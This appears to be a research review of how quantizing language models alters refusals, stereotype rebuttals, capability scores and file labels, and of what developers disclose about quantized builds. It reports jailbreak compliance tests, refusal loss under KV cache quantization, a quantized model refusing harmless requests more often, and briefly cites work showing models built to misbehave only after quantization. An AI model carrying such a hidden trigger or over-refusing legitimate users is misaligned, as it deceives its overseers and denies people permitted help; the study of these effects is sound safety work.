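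*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found the same instability without quantization. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. A tester who takes one answer per prompt from each build at a high temperature will see many changed refusals that quantization did not cause. Taking several answers per prompt would help separate the changes caused by quantization from those caused by random sampling.

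### Stereotypes in open-ended writing

Refusal tests use plainly harmful requests. Many other requests are less clear-cut and simply take a stereotype for granted. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) studied how quantized models respond to these.

Ferrara tested Qwen3.6-27B at eight precision levels and Gemma 4 31B at six, from 16 bits down to just over 2, using llama.cpp formats. The study also included Bonsai-27B, which another company made by training Qwen3.6-27B further at 1 bit per weight. Ferrara sorted the results by effective bits per weight, because the builds labeled "3-bit" store 4.0 and 4.3 bits.

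One set of prompts, CEB, asks a model to continue 160 articles that each open with a stereotype. Each build wrote five continuations per opening. The other set, MBTP, has 320 requests for advice, stories and posts in eight languages. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini, labeled each answer. Their labels included endorsing the stereotype and going along with the request without endorsing it. An answer counts as a rebuttal if it challenges or corrects the stereotype, or declines to continue.

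One opening is a complaint that atheist parents raise children without a moral compass. The 16-bit Qwen model declined to continue it and offered to discuss moral education in secular homes. Bonsai continued it, warning of "a culture of nihilism".

Claude labeled 85.6% of 16-bit Qwen's CEB answers and 63.4% of 16-bit Gemma's as rebuttals. The table shows the percentage-point change from those rates for some of the smaller builds. It compares Bonsai with the 16-bit Qwen model.

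| Build | Effective bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements | Answers that only repeat the opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen Q4 | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.2 | 0.1% |
| Qwen Q3 | 4.31 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 0.0% |
| Gemma Q3 | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 | 0.0% |
| Qwen IQ2 | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | 26.1% |
| Qwen IQ1_M | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | 53.0% |
| Gemma IQ2 | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | 0.1% |
| Bonsai (1-bit) | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | 5.6% |

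Rebuttals stayed within 5 points of the original level at 4.0 bits and above, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so the bit width at which the loss begins is unknown.

The low-precision builds failed in different ways. Qwen's two smallest builds often copied the article's opening and then stopped. Ferrara calls an answer an echo if it adds fewer than 60 new letters. Among answers that did continue the article, the 2.79-bit build's rebuttal rate fell by only 3.0 points, so nearly all of its overall loss came from echoes. The 2.27-bit build's rate still fell by 19.7 points among those answers.

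A user would probably notice a model that repeats the prompt. Gemma at 2.22 bits and Bonsai are more worrying because they kept writing and their answers endorsed the stereotype more often. For Bonsai, the main change was a drop in explicit refusals to continue, which made up 2.9% of its answers, compared with 26.1% for the 16-bit Qwen model. For Gemma, it was a drop in answers that worked a correction into the text, from 52.8% to 28.3%.

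Echoes also led to labeling errors by one of the judges. Before Ferrara added a rule for them, Claude had labeled 134 echoes as endorsements, treating words repeated from the benchmark as the model's opinion.

To check the judges further, one person labeled 80 of the English CEB answers. Ferrara weighted this sample to represent the larger set and estimated that 47% of answers were rebuttals by the person's labels, 76% by Claude's and 63% by Gemini's. Both judges therefore overstate how often models rebut stereotypes. Changes measured by the same judge are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, provided that the judge's errors do not vary with the model's precision. The human sample is too small to rule out such variation.

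The general pattern holds when only answers that both judges labeled as rebuttals are counted. The rebuttal rate then changed by −1.9 to +3.0 points at 4.0 bits and above, and fell by 12.5 to 44.4 points at 2.8 bits and below. But the size of Gemma's decline depends on the judge. By Gemini's labels, Gemma's rebuttals fell by 9.8 points and its endorsements rose by 5.0. The human sample contained no Gemma answers, so it cannot show which judge is more accurate on them.

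Ferrara has considerably revised the conclusions of *QuantiBias*. The first version, from July 2026, presented increased bias as the main side effect of quantization in general, but the current results do not support that claim for builds at 4 bits and above.

### What refusal and multiple-choice tests miss

Ferrara also ran the shorter tests that converters are more likely to use. Bonsai refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests, close to the 16-bit Qwen model's 99.3%, even though it now almost never declined to continue stereotyped articles. Gemma at 2.22 bits got every question right on a sample of BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test. Ferrara used only questions whose text doesn't reveal which of two people is the answer, so the right choice is always "unknown".

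These tests do not measure the lost behaviour because they never prompt the model to write a passage in which it could correct a stereotype or elaborate on it. They use directly harmful requests, which give the model a reason to refuse, and multiple-choice questions, which give it a list of options.

The short tests picked up some damage. Bonsai's BBQ accuracy fell by 7.7 points, and Gemma's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 5.7 points. Someone who ran the whole set would have had a reason to investigate both. But these were modest changes in other behaviours, and they gave little sign that rebuttals had fallen by more than 25 points. The 2.79-bit Qwen build passed every short test even though a quarter of its CEB answers were echoes.

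Even an open-ended test can miss the loss if it counts only endorsements. On the MBTP requests, Bonsai's rebuttals fell by 11.6 points, but its endorsements rose by only 1.8. It mostly complied with the loaded requests without stating the stereotypes as true. Results also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen's endorsement rate on MBTP was 9.5 to 15.1 points lower in every build that Ferrara tested both ways, a much bigger difference than the one between 8-bit and 4-bit builds.

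Multiple-choice tests can still detect changes that don't show up in averages. Earlier work that Ferrara cites found that after 3-bit quantization, models gave stereotypical answers to 6% to 21% of the BBQ items they had previously answered without bias. The experiment covered three models of up to about 7 billion weights at five precision levels, from 16 bits to 3, with 12,148 items and five runs of each. At 4 bits, the models became biased on 2.5% to 5.6% of items, while perplexity rose by less than 3%. The rate at which the models chose "unknown" also fell by 17.4%.

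The counts of newly biased items leave out items that improved. That matters because *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found that changes in the two directions often cancel in the overall score. The earlier studies it reviews found reduced bias, increased bias or no effect, depending on the model and benchmark. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed results across 13 benchmarks. Quantization could make models less toxic and had no significant effect on sentiment, but aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping in generated text.

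Most of this evidence is in English, which may make quantization look safer than it is. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) report in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* that how much fairness a model loses varies between languages, and that the loss of safety is especially large outside English. They reduced both losses by identifying the weights that matter most for fairness and safety and protecting them during quantization.

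Ferrara's results also vary by language. In French, Qwen's endorsements rose by 6 to 7 points at 4.3 and 2.8 bits, and Bonsai's were 14 points above the 16-bit level. But the prompts in each language were about a different nationality, so the subject matter could be the cause. A few differences like these would also appear by chance among the 96 comparisons in that part of the study.

### Refusals and the KV cache

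A model can lose refusals even if its weights stay at 16 bits. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, quantized only the KV cache in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Their main measure was the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance:

refusals lost = (requests refused at 16 bits but answered at low precision) ÷ (requests refused at 16 bits)

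With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8%. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits. No low bit width was safe for every model. Larger models often kept their refusals at lower bit widths, but Qwen2.5-72B still lost 98.4% at 2 bits.

Mistral is the clearest example of a hidden failure, because its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. Qwen's collapse would have been easy to notice because the model had stopped working properly in general. At 6 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity was already 1,803 times higher, and its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%.

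Xu and colleagues (ICML 2026) identified refusals with an automatic classifier that agreed well with human labels. Most of their experiments simulated quantization, but they also tested Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM, which offers two 8-bit floating-point (FP8) formats for the KV cache. The e5m2 format covers a wider range of values than e4m3 but spaces them further apart. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with e5m2 and 7.1% with e4m3, compared with 0.2% in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values. A host that discloses only an "8-bit KV cache" therefore omits the number format, which can greatly affect how many refusals the model loses.

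The paper traces the damage to outliers. Each entry in the cache is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. When refusal depends on channels with small values, a quantization scale set by the outliers can destroy the refusal signal while perplexity barely changes.

As with weights, giving small groups their own scales can help. With groups of 64 channels, Gemma's loss at 2 bits fell from about 92% to 2.7%. The same change hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, but keeping the cache for its first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. The procedure for choosing a remedy takes about 35 minutes on a GPU. A companion paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attributes the differences between models more to their later training, which includes learning to refuse, than to their architecture.

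### Why the 4-bit results disagree

Several small models in Kadadekar's study lost a large share of their refusals at 4 bits, while Ferrara's two models of about 30 billion weights kept rebutting stereotypes at that precision. Size may partly explain the difference, since Kadadekar's models had at most 7 billion weights and Ferrara's had at least 27 billion. In Kadadekar's study, AWQ lowered the refusal rate by 62 points in the 1-billion-weight Llama model, 23 points in the 3-billion-weight one and 16 points in Mistral 7B. But these are only three models, and Prasad and Pal found no loss from 4-bit AWQ in most of the models they tested.

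The quantization method probably matters more. Kadadekar's large losses at 4 bits were all in AWQ and GPTQ builds, while Ferrara used llama.cpp formats, which keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Kadadekar's llama.cpp builds changed little at 4 bits, so the two studies mostly agree when the formats match.

The method's name is still not enough to predict the result. With 4-bit AWQ, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell 22.7 points in Kadadekar's tests, but Kaya found no significant change in how often the model complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. With GPTQ, its refusal rate fell 20.9 points in Kadadekar's tests, while its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell 5.2 points in Kaya's. Kaya used different prompts and made the builds with different software, and either could explain the difference.

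Refusing a harmful request and rebutting a stereotype are also different behaviours, but this explains little of the conflict, since Ferrara found that the 4-bit Qwen build kept both.

Judge error could considerably change the measured size of an effect. In one of Kaya's tests, harmful replies rose by 6.2 points when an AI judge labeled them and by 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error, when humans labeled them. The judge missed many replies that began to comply and then reached the length limit. Errors like this make small differences between studies hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain a 60-point loss.

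Kaya also investigated why the direction of the change varies. The study applied simple 4-bit rounding to three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one setting, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Quantization raised Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%, by the AI judge's labels, and had no significant effect on the other two models. In the other setting, the models received jailbreaks and wrote the whole reply themselves. Llama 3.2 3B's compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8% after quantization in this setting.

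The Llama model's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 percentage points on harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, and the model had not become better at recognising harm. A higher refusal rate after quantization is not necessarily an improvement, because the model may also be refusing some legitimate users.

These changes could have been a general reaction to any disturbance of that size, or they could have depended on exactly how each weight was rounded. To find out, Kaya took the rounding error E, the difference between the rounded weights and the original weights W, and built models with the weights:

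W + aE

Setting a = 1 reproduces the quantized model, and setting a = −1 reverses the sign of every error. In other versions, Kaya shuffled the errors within small groups or replaced them with random noise of the same size.

The shuffled and random versions changed the results by only +0.4 points on average for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Reversing the errors shifted the estimates in the opposite direction from the real build (−3.0 and +3.7 points), although neither shift was significant by itself. Between a = −1 and a = 2, the effect changed almost linearly, by +4.6 points per unit of a for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama. The comparison is fairly rough because each model had only six shuffled or random versions, but it suggests that the particular pattern of errors mattered.

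If so, two converters can quantize the same model to the same number of bits and produce builds that refuse differently. Kaya's results fit this. Neither model changed significantly in llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format, but another format with the same 5.00 bits per weight made Qwen more compliant.

Perplexity would not reliably distinguish such builds. With half the rounding error (a = ½), Llama's predictions of ordinary text were almost unchanged, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. Rounding to 8 bits changed the judged label on 3% to 10% of prompts in the first setting, but the changes largely cancelled out, and no overall rate changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing each 4-bit build with its original.

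All these studies concern accidental changes. Earlier research that Kaya cites has shown that someone can also deliberately make a model that misbehaves only after it is quantized.

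## What developers publish about their quantized builds

Developers publish many capability scores, but often not for the quantized builds they release. Moonshot AI is an exception, because its models are natively low-precision and its scores apply to the weights people download. Qwen and Google describe the quality of their official quantized builds mostly in words. Some converters test a quantized build alongside the original, usually on a handful of benchmarks. None of the model pages compared here include safety scores, even for the reference builds.

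The table covers eight releases, including two of Moonshot's Kimi models. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 with an official FP8 version, whose description survives in Unsloth's copy, *Qwen3.8 27B FP8*. Google announced the Gemma builds in June 2026 in *Gemma 4 QAT models*. The other three are conversions: one by the chip maker NVIDIA, VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, and vrfai's FP8 build of Qwen3.8-27B, which FriendliAI lists on its site.

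| Release | Precision | Capability scores | Safety scores | Method and calibration data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | INT4 experts | 20 benchmarks, all at INT4 | None | Quantization-aware training |
| Kimi K3 | MXFP4 weights, MXFP8 activations | 45 benchmarks, precision not repeated | None | Quantization-aware training |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16-bit | 25 benchmarks, precision not stated | None | Not applicable |
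| Qwen3.8-27B, official FP8 | FP8 | "Nearly identical" to the original | None | Method named, no calibration data named |
| Gemma 4 QAT | 4-bit Q4_0, plus a mobile format | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | Quantization-aware training |
| Kimi K3, NVIDIA | NVFP4 experts, FP8 attention | 6 benchmarks, on both builds | None | Method named, no calibration data used |
| Kimi K3, VESSL | INT4 experts, FP8 activations | 4 benchmarks, compared with published scores | None | Method named, no calibration data named |
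| Qwen3.8-27B, vrfai | FP8, some parts 16-bit | 10 benchmarks, on both builds | None | Method named, 512 samples of news text |

### Models released at low precision

Moonshot AI labels its Kimi K2 Thinking scores as INT4 results but is less explicit about Kimi K3. Its K3 page gives the precision in a summary of the design but not in the long notes on testing. The K3 scores almost certainly come from the 4-bit weights, because Moonshot trained the model for that precision from supervised fine-tuning onward.

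About a dozen of Kimi K3's 45 scores come from outside testers and leaderboards, such as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot doesn't say whether those testers ran the released file themselves or used a hosted copy, which might have had different KV cache settings.

Moonshot also compares Kimi K3 with four closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It gives their reasoning settings and, for many tests, the software that ran them, but not their precision. The public can't inspect a closed model's files, so the developer is the only direct source for its precision. A buyer may be able to compare models fairly without knowing their precision, as long as each score belongs to the version on sale. But Moonshot's table doesn't establish that for the closed models.

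### Official quantized builds without scores

Qwen's notes on its tests of Qwen3.8-27B cover sampling temperatures, context window length, an eight-hour time limit on one coding test, and the commands that Qwen blocked on another to prevent cheating. They don't give the precision of the weights tested. The converter vrfai warns on its own build that Qwen measured the scores on the 16-bit originals. That is very likely correct, since the main release is 16-bit, but users shouldn't have to learn it from a third party.

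Qwen says its official FP8 build uses "fine-grained" FP8 quantization with a block size of 128, and calls the build's performance metrics "nearly identical" to the original model's. The claim is plausible, because most published tests find little or no average loss at 8 bits. But "nearly identical" could mean a loss of 0.1 points or 1 point, and the loss could be concentrated in one kind of task. Qwen presumably has the numbers behind the comparison, so publishing them would take very little effort.

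Qwen was more precise in 2025 about the FP8 version of another model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. It said that the results on the page came from the 16-bit model "prior to FP8 quantization". Readers could therefore tell which model had been tested, but not how well the FP8 build performed.

Google used quantization-aware training for its Gemma 4 builds. All sizes come in the 4-bit Q4_0 format, and the two smallest also come in a format for phones. In the phone format, Google stores some parts of the model at 2 bits and keeps the "core reasoning layers" at higher precision. It also compresses the KV cache. According to the announcement, this saves storage "without making the model less smart", but it includes no test results to support the claim.

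Google claims that its quantized Gemma 4 builds have higher overall quality than builds made with ordinary post-training quantization. Readers can't use that comparison to judge whether the original Gemma 4 scores still apply, because a build can be better than those and still be noticeably worse than the original model.

Quantization-aware training also makes it harder to identify the source of a quantized build. The training changes the weights before they are rounded, and Google released the retrained weights in unquantized form too, so that others could convert them. The same Gemma model now has two unquantized versions, and the scores published at launch apply only to the original. A developer who describes a build as "made from the 16-bit Gemma 4 weights" has not specified which version they used.

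### Tests of a quantized build beside its original

NVIDIA published the most useful comparison of Kimi K3 builds. The company changed the expert weights from one 4-bit format to another and reduced some attention weights from 16 bits to FP8. It then ran the original and its own build on six benchmarks with the same sampling settings. The differences in score ranged from −0.8 to +0.5 points and averaged −0.1.

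Four of those benchmarks also appear in VESSL's tests. VESSL converted the experts to INT4 with one scale per 128 weights, and compared its scores with the ones Moonshot had published. Together, the figures show why it matters who tested the original:

| Benchmark | Original, published by Moonshot | Original, tested by NVIDIA | NVIDIA's build | VESSL's build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
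| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.6 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 80.3 | 80.2 | Not tested |

NVIDIA's build scored 8 points below Moonshot's published figure on Terminal-Bench and more than 6 points below it on MMMU-Pro. These gaps come almost entirely from how the two companies ran the tests rather than from quantization, since the original model scored about as low when NVIDIA tested it. Differences in testing can also hide a loss. VESSL's build scored 7.3 points above the published figure on AA-LCR, but VESSL warns readers not to treat this as an improvement, because it used an AI judge that it had not checked against the original model.

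VESSL reports that all four scores fall within two standard errors of Moonshot's. This is a weak test. On GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions, the margin is 3.6 points either way, so a true loss of 2 or 3 points would usually pass. The margin also accounts for chance variation only in VESSL's score, not in Moonshot's. NVIDIA gives no margins of error. Neither company's page includes the question-by-question results that readers would need for a paired test such as McNemar's.

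NVIDIA's recommended launch command stores the KV cache in FP8, but NVIDIA doesn't state whether both builds used that setting in the comparison. The comparison includes any loss from the FP8 cache if only the quantized build used it, but not if both did.

AMD, another chip maker, reports only one benchmark in the accuracy table of its *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8*, the school mathematics set GSM8K. The score fell from 96.82 to 96.36, which AMD describes as a "recovery" of 99.52%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the quantized build gave 48 wrong answers and the original gave 42, a difference that could easily be chance. The choice of test is a larger problem. Kimi K3 is built for long programming tasks and can already solve nearly all of these problems, so a model could lose a good deal of ability on hard tasks and still score well on GSM8K.

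The most careful test of the group comes from vrfai, which is not a developer or a chip maker. Before testing its FP8 build of Qwen3.8-27B, vrfai ran the original weights twice, changing only the number of requests processed together. With reasoning turned on, the original's scores differed by up to 2.3 points between runs. On tasks with short answers, they differed by no more than 0.13 points, so vrfai used eight such tasks for most of its comparison.

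The FP8 build showed no measurable difference on seven of the eight tasks. On AI2D, a set of 3,088 questions about diagrams, it lost 2.5 points, far more than the variation between runs. vrfai corrected for the number of tests it ran, so this loss is unlikely to be due to chance. On the two tasks with reasoning, the build lost 1.6 and 1.3 points. vrfai attributes both losses to noise, although the 1.3-point loss is larger than the 1.0-point difference between its two runs of the original.

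These results show that an FP8 build can be "nearly identical" on most tasks and clearly worse on one. Qwen's official FP8 build may not have the same weakness, because vrfai used a different recipe. All ten tasks involve images, so the results offer little guidance about coding, the main use Qwen advertises.

### Missing safety scores

None of these pages has a refusal rate, bias score or other safety result for a quantized build. The developers' own model pages for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B have none for the reference build either. A converter who wanted to show that quantization had preserved refusals would have no published figure to compare with and would need to test both builds.

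Moonshot publishes a few refusal counts on Kimi K3's page for competitors' models, but none for Kimi K3. It includes them to explain the competitors' scores on one of its in-house coding benchmarks, which contains cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot reports that GPT-5.5 refused 3 of the 80 tasks and that Claude Fable 5 had one refusal and 13 "fallbacks".

NVIDIA includes a general warning that the original model was trained on text containing toxic language and social biases and may amplify them. The warning would apply equally to almost any language model at any precision, so users can't tell from it whether quantization made the problem worse.

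Developers may publish safety results in separate reports, and large companies often do for their main models. But these results would usually describe the reference build, and Kadadekar's tests showed that a quantized build can score well on general quality without having kept its refusals.

### What the Transparency Index found

Companies across the industry often give incomplete accounts of their testing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. Its indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it, with notes on what a company must disclose to earn each point.

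The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba. But some companies also stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before.

The finding most relevant to quantization is that companies usually disclose tests of capabilities and risks but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Outsiders need to know, among other details, the precision the model ran at. Otherwise, someone who gets a lower score than the developer cannot tell whether the cause is quantization, the test software or a mistake.

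Companies that release a model's weights aren't necessarily open about anything else. Among those that do, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the Index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. Some of that gap reflects how much effort companies put into reporting. Those that prepared their own reports for the Index scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues had to gather the information on Alibaba and DeepSeek themselves.

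Wan and colleagues found that risk evaluations were common, but the model pages above have none. These findings are compatible because the Index drew on everything a company had published about its flagship model, while a person choosing a download generally sees one page about one build.

### How far a precision label identifies a build

When a developer or converter publishes no test results, users have to rely on the precision label. Ferrara checked how well the labels match the files by measuring the effective bits per weight of 15 builds. For six of the quantized and 16-bit builds, Ferrara read the size and format of every block of weights in the file, and for most of the others, divided the file's size by the number of weights.

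| Label | Bits in the name | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 8.51 | 8.51 |
| UD-Q6_K_XL | 6 | 7.63 | 7.17 |
| UD-Q5_K_XL | 5 | 5.96 | Not tested |
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 4 | 5.24 | 4.90 |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 3 | 4.31 | 4.01 |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.79 | 2.22 |

Every quantized build stores more bits than its name suggests. The largest gap is in Qwen's "3-bit" build, which at 4.31 bits is 44% above its label. (An August 2026 article on an earlier version of the study reported the error in the opposite direction. The measurements in the current paper show that the labels make the files sound smaller than they are.)

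Scales and higher-precision parts take up the extra space. In the "2-bit" Qwen build, the large feed-forward layers average 2.13 bits, the attention weights 3.55 and the output layer 4.53. The file mixes eight quantization formats. Ferrara notes that converters choose these mixtures by measuring errors on capability data, so there is no reason to expect the mixtures to protect a model against bias.

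The same label can also mean different things for different models. UD-IQ2_XXS means 2.79 bits per weight in Qwen and 2.22 in Gemma, so the Qwen build uses about a quarter more. The labels put the builds of any one model in the right order, but they are much less reliable for comparing models or the results of different studies. Someone who tested the two "3-bit" builds and found no increase in bias might report that 3 bits is safe, when both builds use at least 4 bits per weight.

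The labels on small models can be much less accurate. Patodiya found that the q2_K and q3_K files of a half-billion-weight Qwen coding model in the Ollama library use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight. These formats pack weights into blocks of 256, but many of this model's rows have 896 weights, or three and a half blocks, so the quantizing program switches to 4-bit formats for 96 to 144 of the 169 weight matrices. The "2-bit" file has more bits per weight than Ferrara's "4-bit" build of the 27-billion-weight Qwen model.

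This error is harmless if the user only cares about quality, since the file is better than its name implies. But it misleads anyone who uses the file to study the effects of 2-bit quantization, and the file saves less memory than expected.

The same label can also mean different things in different versions of the software. When Patodiya rebuilt the Q2_K version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, an older mixture of formats gave 2.96 bits per weight and the current llama.cpp mixture gave 3.16, because the current one stores 32 blocks of attention weights in a 3-bit format. Both builds would be labeled "Q2_K", but the one with the older mixture solved none of 164 programming tasks and the one with the current mixture solved 21.

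Labels from chip makers omit details too. NVIDIA's build of Kimi K3 is labeled "NVFP4" but also has FP8 attention weights, while AMD's file name includes "AttnFP8". NVIDIA lists the download as about 1.6 terabytes for 2.8 trillion weights, or roughly 4.6 bits per weight.

Even a correct bit count doesn't specify how a model was quantized. At least three kinds of FP8 build exist for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's official build has a scale for each block of weights, while vrfai's has one for each weight matrix, which makes it more sensitive to outliers. The third, on a page titled *Qwen3.8-27B*, uses the same format as Qwen's and leaves the same 882 parts of the model unquantized, but its converter adjusted the weights with AWQ before rounding them.

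The converter compared predictions at about 143,000 positions in sample text. Where the original model was confident of the next token, the plain FP8 recipe led to a different choice 1.45% of the time, compared with 0.79% for the version with AWQ. The converter measured its own product, and the figures don't show whether users would notice the improvement. But they do show a difference that the label and the effective bits per weight would not, because both recipes produce the same format with the same parts quantized.

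Patodiya recommends that registries record the effective bits per weight next to the label, along with the recipe and any calibration data. A program can calculate the bits per weight from the file, so this figure would be easy to add. The recipe and calibration data are harder to recover later, so the converter needs to record them when making the build.

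## Untested quantized files in public registries

Users can guess a file's size from its precision label, but not whether the model works. Patodiya found that seven of 305 files (2.3%) in the official Ollama library could barely write code, although other builds of most of the same models could do so. All seven were low-bit builds of models with at most four billion weights, and their pages carried no warning.

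### The census

In August 2026, Patodiya collected all 305 chat-trained, code-capable GGUF builds of up to 8 GB in the library, covering 15 model lines. Patodiya also tested 22 popular files that volunteers had uploaded to Hugging Face.

Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short Python tasks that every healthy build of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder could solve, so a very low score would suggest that something had broken. Patodiya then tested the seven suspect files on HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks. A file had to solve at least 17, or about 10%, to count as working, and none of the seven solved more than six.

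| Build in the Ollama library | Screen (of 15) | Full test (of 164) | Another converter's build, same screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, q2_K | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, q3_K_S | 0 | 0 | 8 (nearest level available) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, q3_K_M | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, q3_K_L | 0 | 0 | 8 (nearest level available) |
| Phi-3.5-mini, q2_K | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, one 2-bit and one 3-bit build | 2 or fewer | 6 or fewer | 0 and 3 |

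Some of the broken models wrote until they reached the length limit, and some repeated short fragments. Others restated the problem in fluent prose but never wrote the program. A user could easily blame this last failure on the prompt or the original model.

Patodiya also checked a sample of 66 files that had passed the screen and found none that were non-functional. If the sample was random, up to about 4% of the files that pass could still be non-functional.

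The 2.3% figure covers only one registry, one kind of task and fairly small files. Patodiya calls the count of seven a lower bound because it leaves out models that score badly at every precision, such as DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-weight coding model. The count also doesn't measure how many people downloaded a broken file. In May 2026, Ollama's page for one of the failing builds, *qwen2.5-coder:3b-instruct-q2_K*, showed 15.7 million downloads, but that appears to be the total for the whole Qwen2.5-Coder line. The page described the models as having "significant improvements in code generation".

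### Rebuilding the failing files

In the first version of the paper, from September 2026, Patodiya attributed the four Qwen failures to a bad batch of conversions. This was a reasonable reading of the table because the four files were neighbouring low-bit levels of one model, its 4-bit build worked well, and other converters' low-bit builds solved 8 to 14 of the 15 tasks. The two Llama builds seemed different because other converters' versions failed too, so Patodiya concluded that a one-billion-weight model could not work at such low precision.

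The comparison between converters had not controlled for calibration. The GitHub user mitoyosh reproduced one of the failures on different hardware and suggested that the files failed because they were made without an importance matrix. Patodiya then tested this idea.

Patodiya first rebuilt five of the seven files, leaving out the Llama pair, by quantizing the developers' original weights to the same level without an importance matrix. Every tensor (an array of weights) in the five rebuilt files matched the one in Ollama's version. Ollama's copies were therefore intact, came from the right weights, and were identical to what the uncalibrated recipe produces.

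The second step was to add an importance matrix and change nothing else. At three of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's four failing levels, the score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 of the 164 tasks. Phi-3.5-mini's score rose from 4 to 9 of the 15 screening tasks when Patodiya calibrated a build using llama.cpp's current mixture of formats.

The new diagnosis requires a different repair. If Ollama had responded to the first version by rerunning the same conversion, it would have produced the same broken files.

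The same uncalibrated recipe left the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder working, however, and Patodiya does not know why the larger model was more fragile. A registry would therefore lose some good files if it banned uncalibrated low-bit builds. Accepting every calibrated build would still mean assuming, without testing, that calibration had prevented the failure. Most of the evidence comes from one Qwen model, so nobody yet knows how common this kind of failure is in other models.

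Qwen's own GGUF page for the 3B model has only two of the four low-bit levels, and the labels indicate that Qwen applied AWQ first. Ollama offers all four levels without calibration.

The broken files may also have misled researchers. Patodiya cites a code completion study that measured 0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at q2_K through Ollama and recommended Q4_K_M for models with three billion or more weights. Patodiya's calibrated Q2_K builds solved about two thirds of HumanEval+. Patodiya has not confirmed which file the study used. If it was Ollama's, the researchers blamed 2-bit precision for a failure caused by a bad quantization recipe.

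### Knowing how a file was made

Ollama's five files don't work, even though they would pass a very strict check of their origin, because anyone with the right weights and recipe can reproduce them exactly. Someone has to run a model to discover a failure like this, though a record of how the converter made the file can help explain it.

The reverse also happens: a file can differ from an honest rebuild and work just as well. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and asked whether an outsider could rebuild their files bit for bit. Of the 198 repositories in scope:

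- 148 had public full-precision weights and, where there was a record of an importance matrix, a public copy of that too. This counts the weights of the declared base model.
- 62 had a file with a record of an importance matrix.
- 19 had a model card, the page describing a model, that named the llama.cpp release used. Eighteen of these came from two publishers' standard templates.
- None recorded the compiler settings or the type of processor used for quantization.

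Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files, one Q4_K_M and one Q8_0 from each of four well-documented repositories by the volunteer converter bartowski. They could not reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files using only the information on the model cards.

The missing details were the exact mixture of formats, which can differ from the standard mixture for a label, and a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This tiny difference in rounding can change which scale the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored integers. With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary x86 processor.

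The compiler setting made almost no difference to quality in the one case that Liu and Tsai measured, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Its perplexity was 10.750 with one setting and 10.744 with the other, which is within noise. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but an exact match, like those in Patodiya's rebuild test, is strong evidence that a file has the expected weights and recipe.

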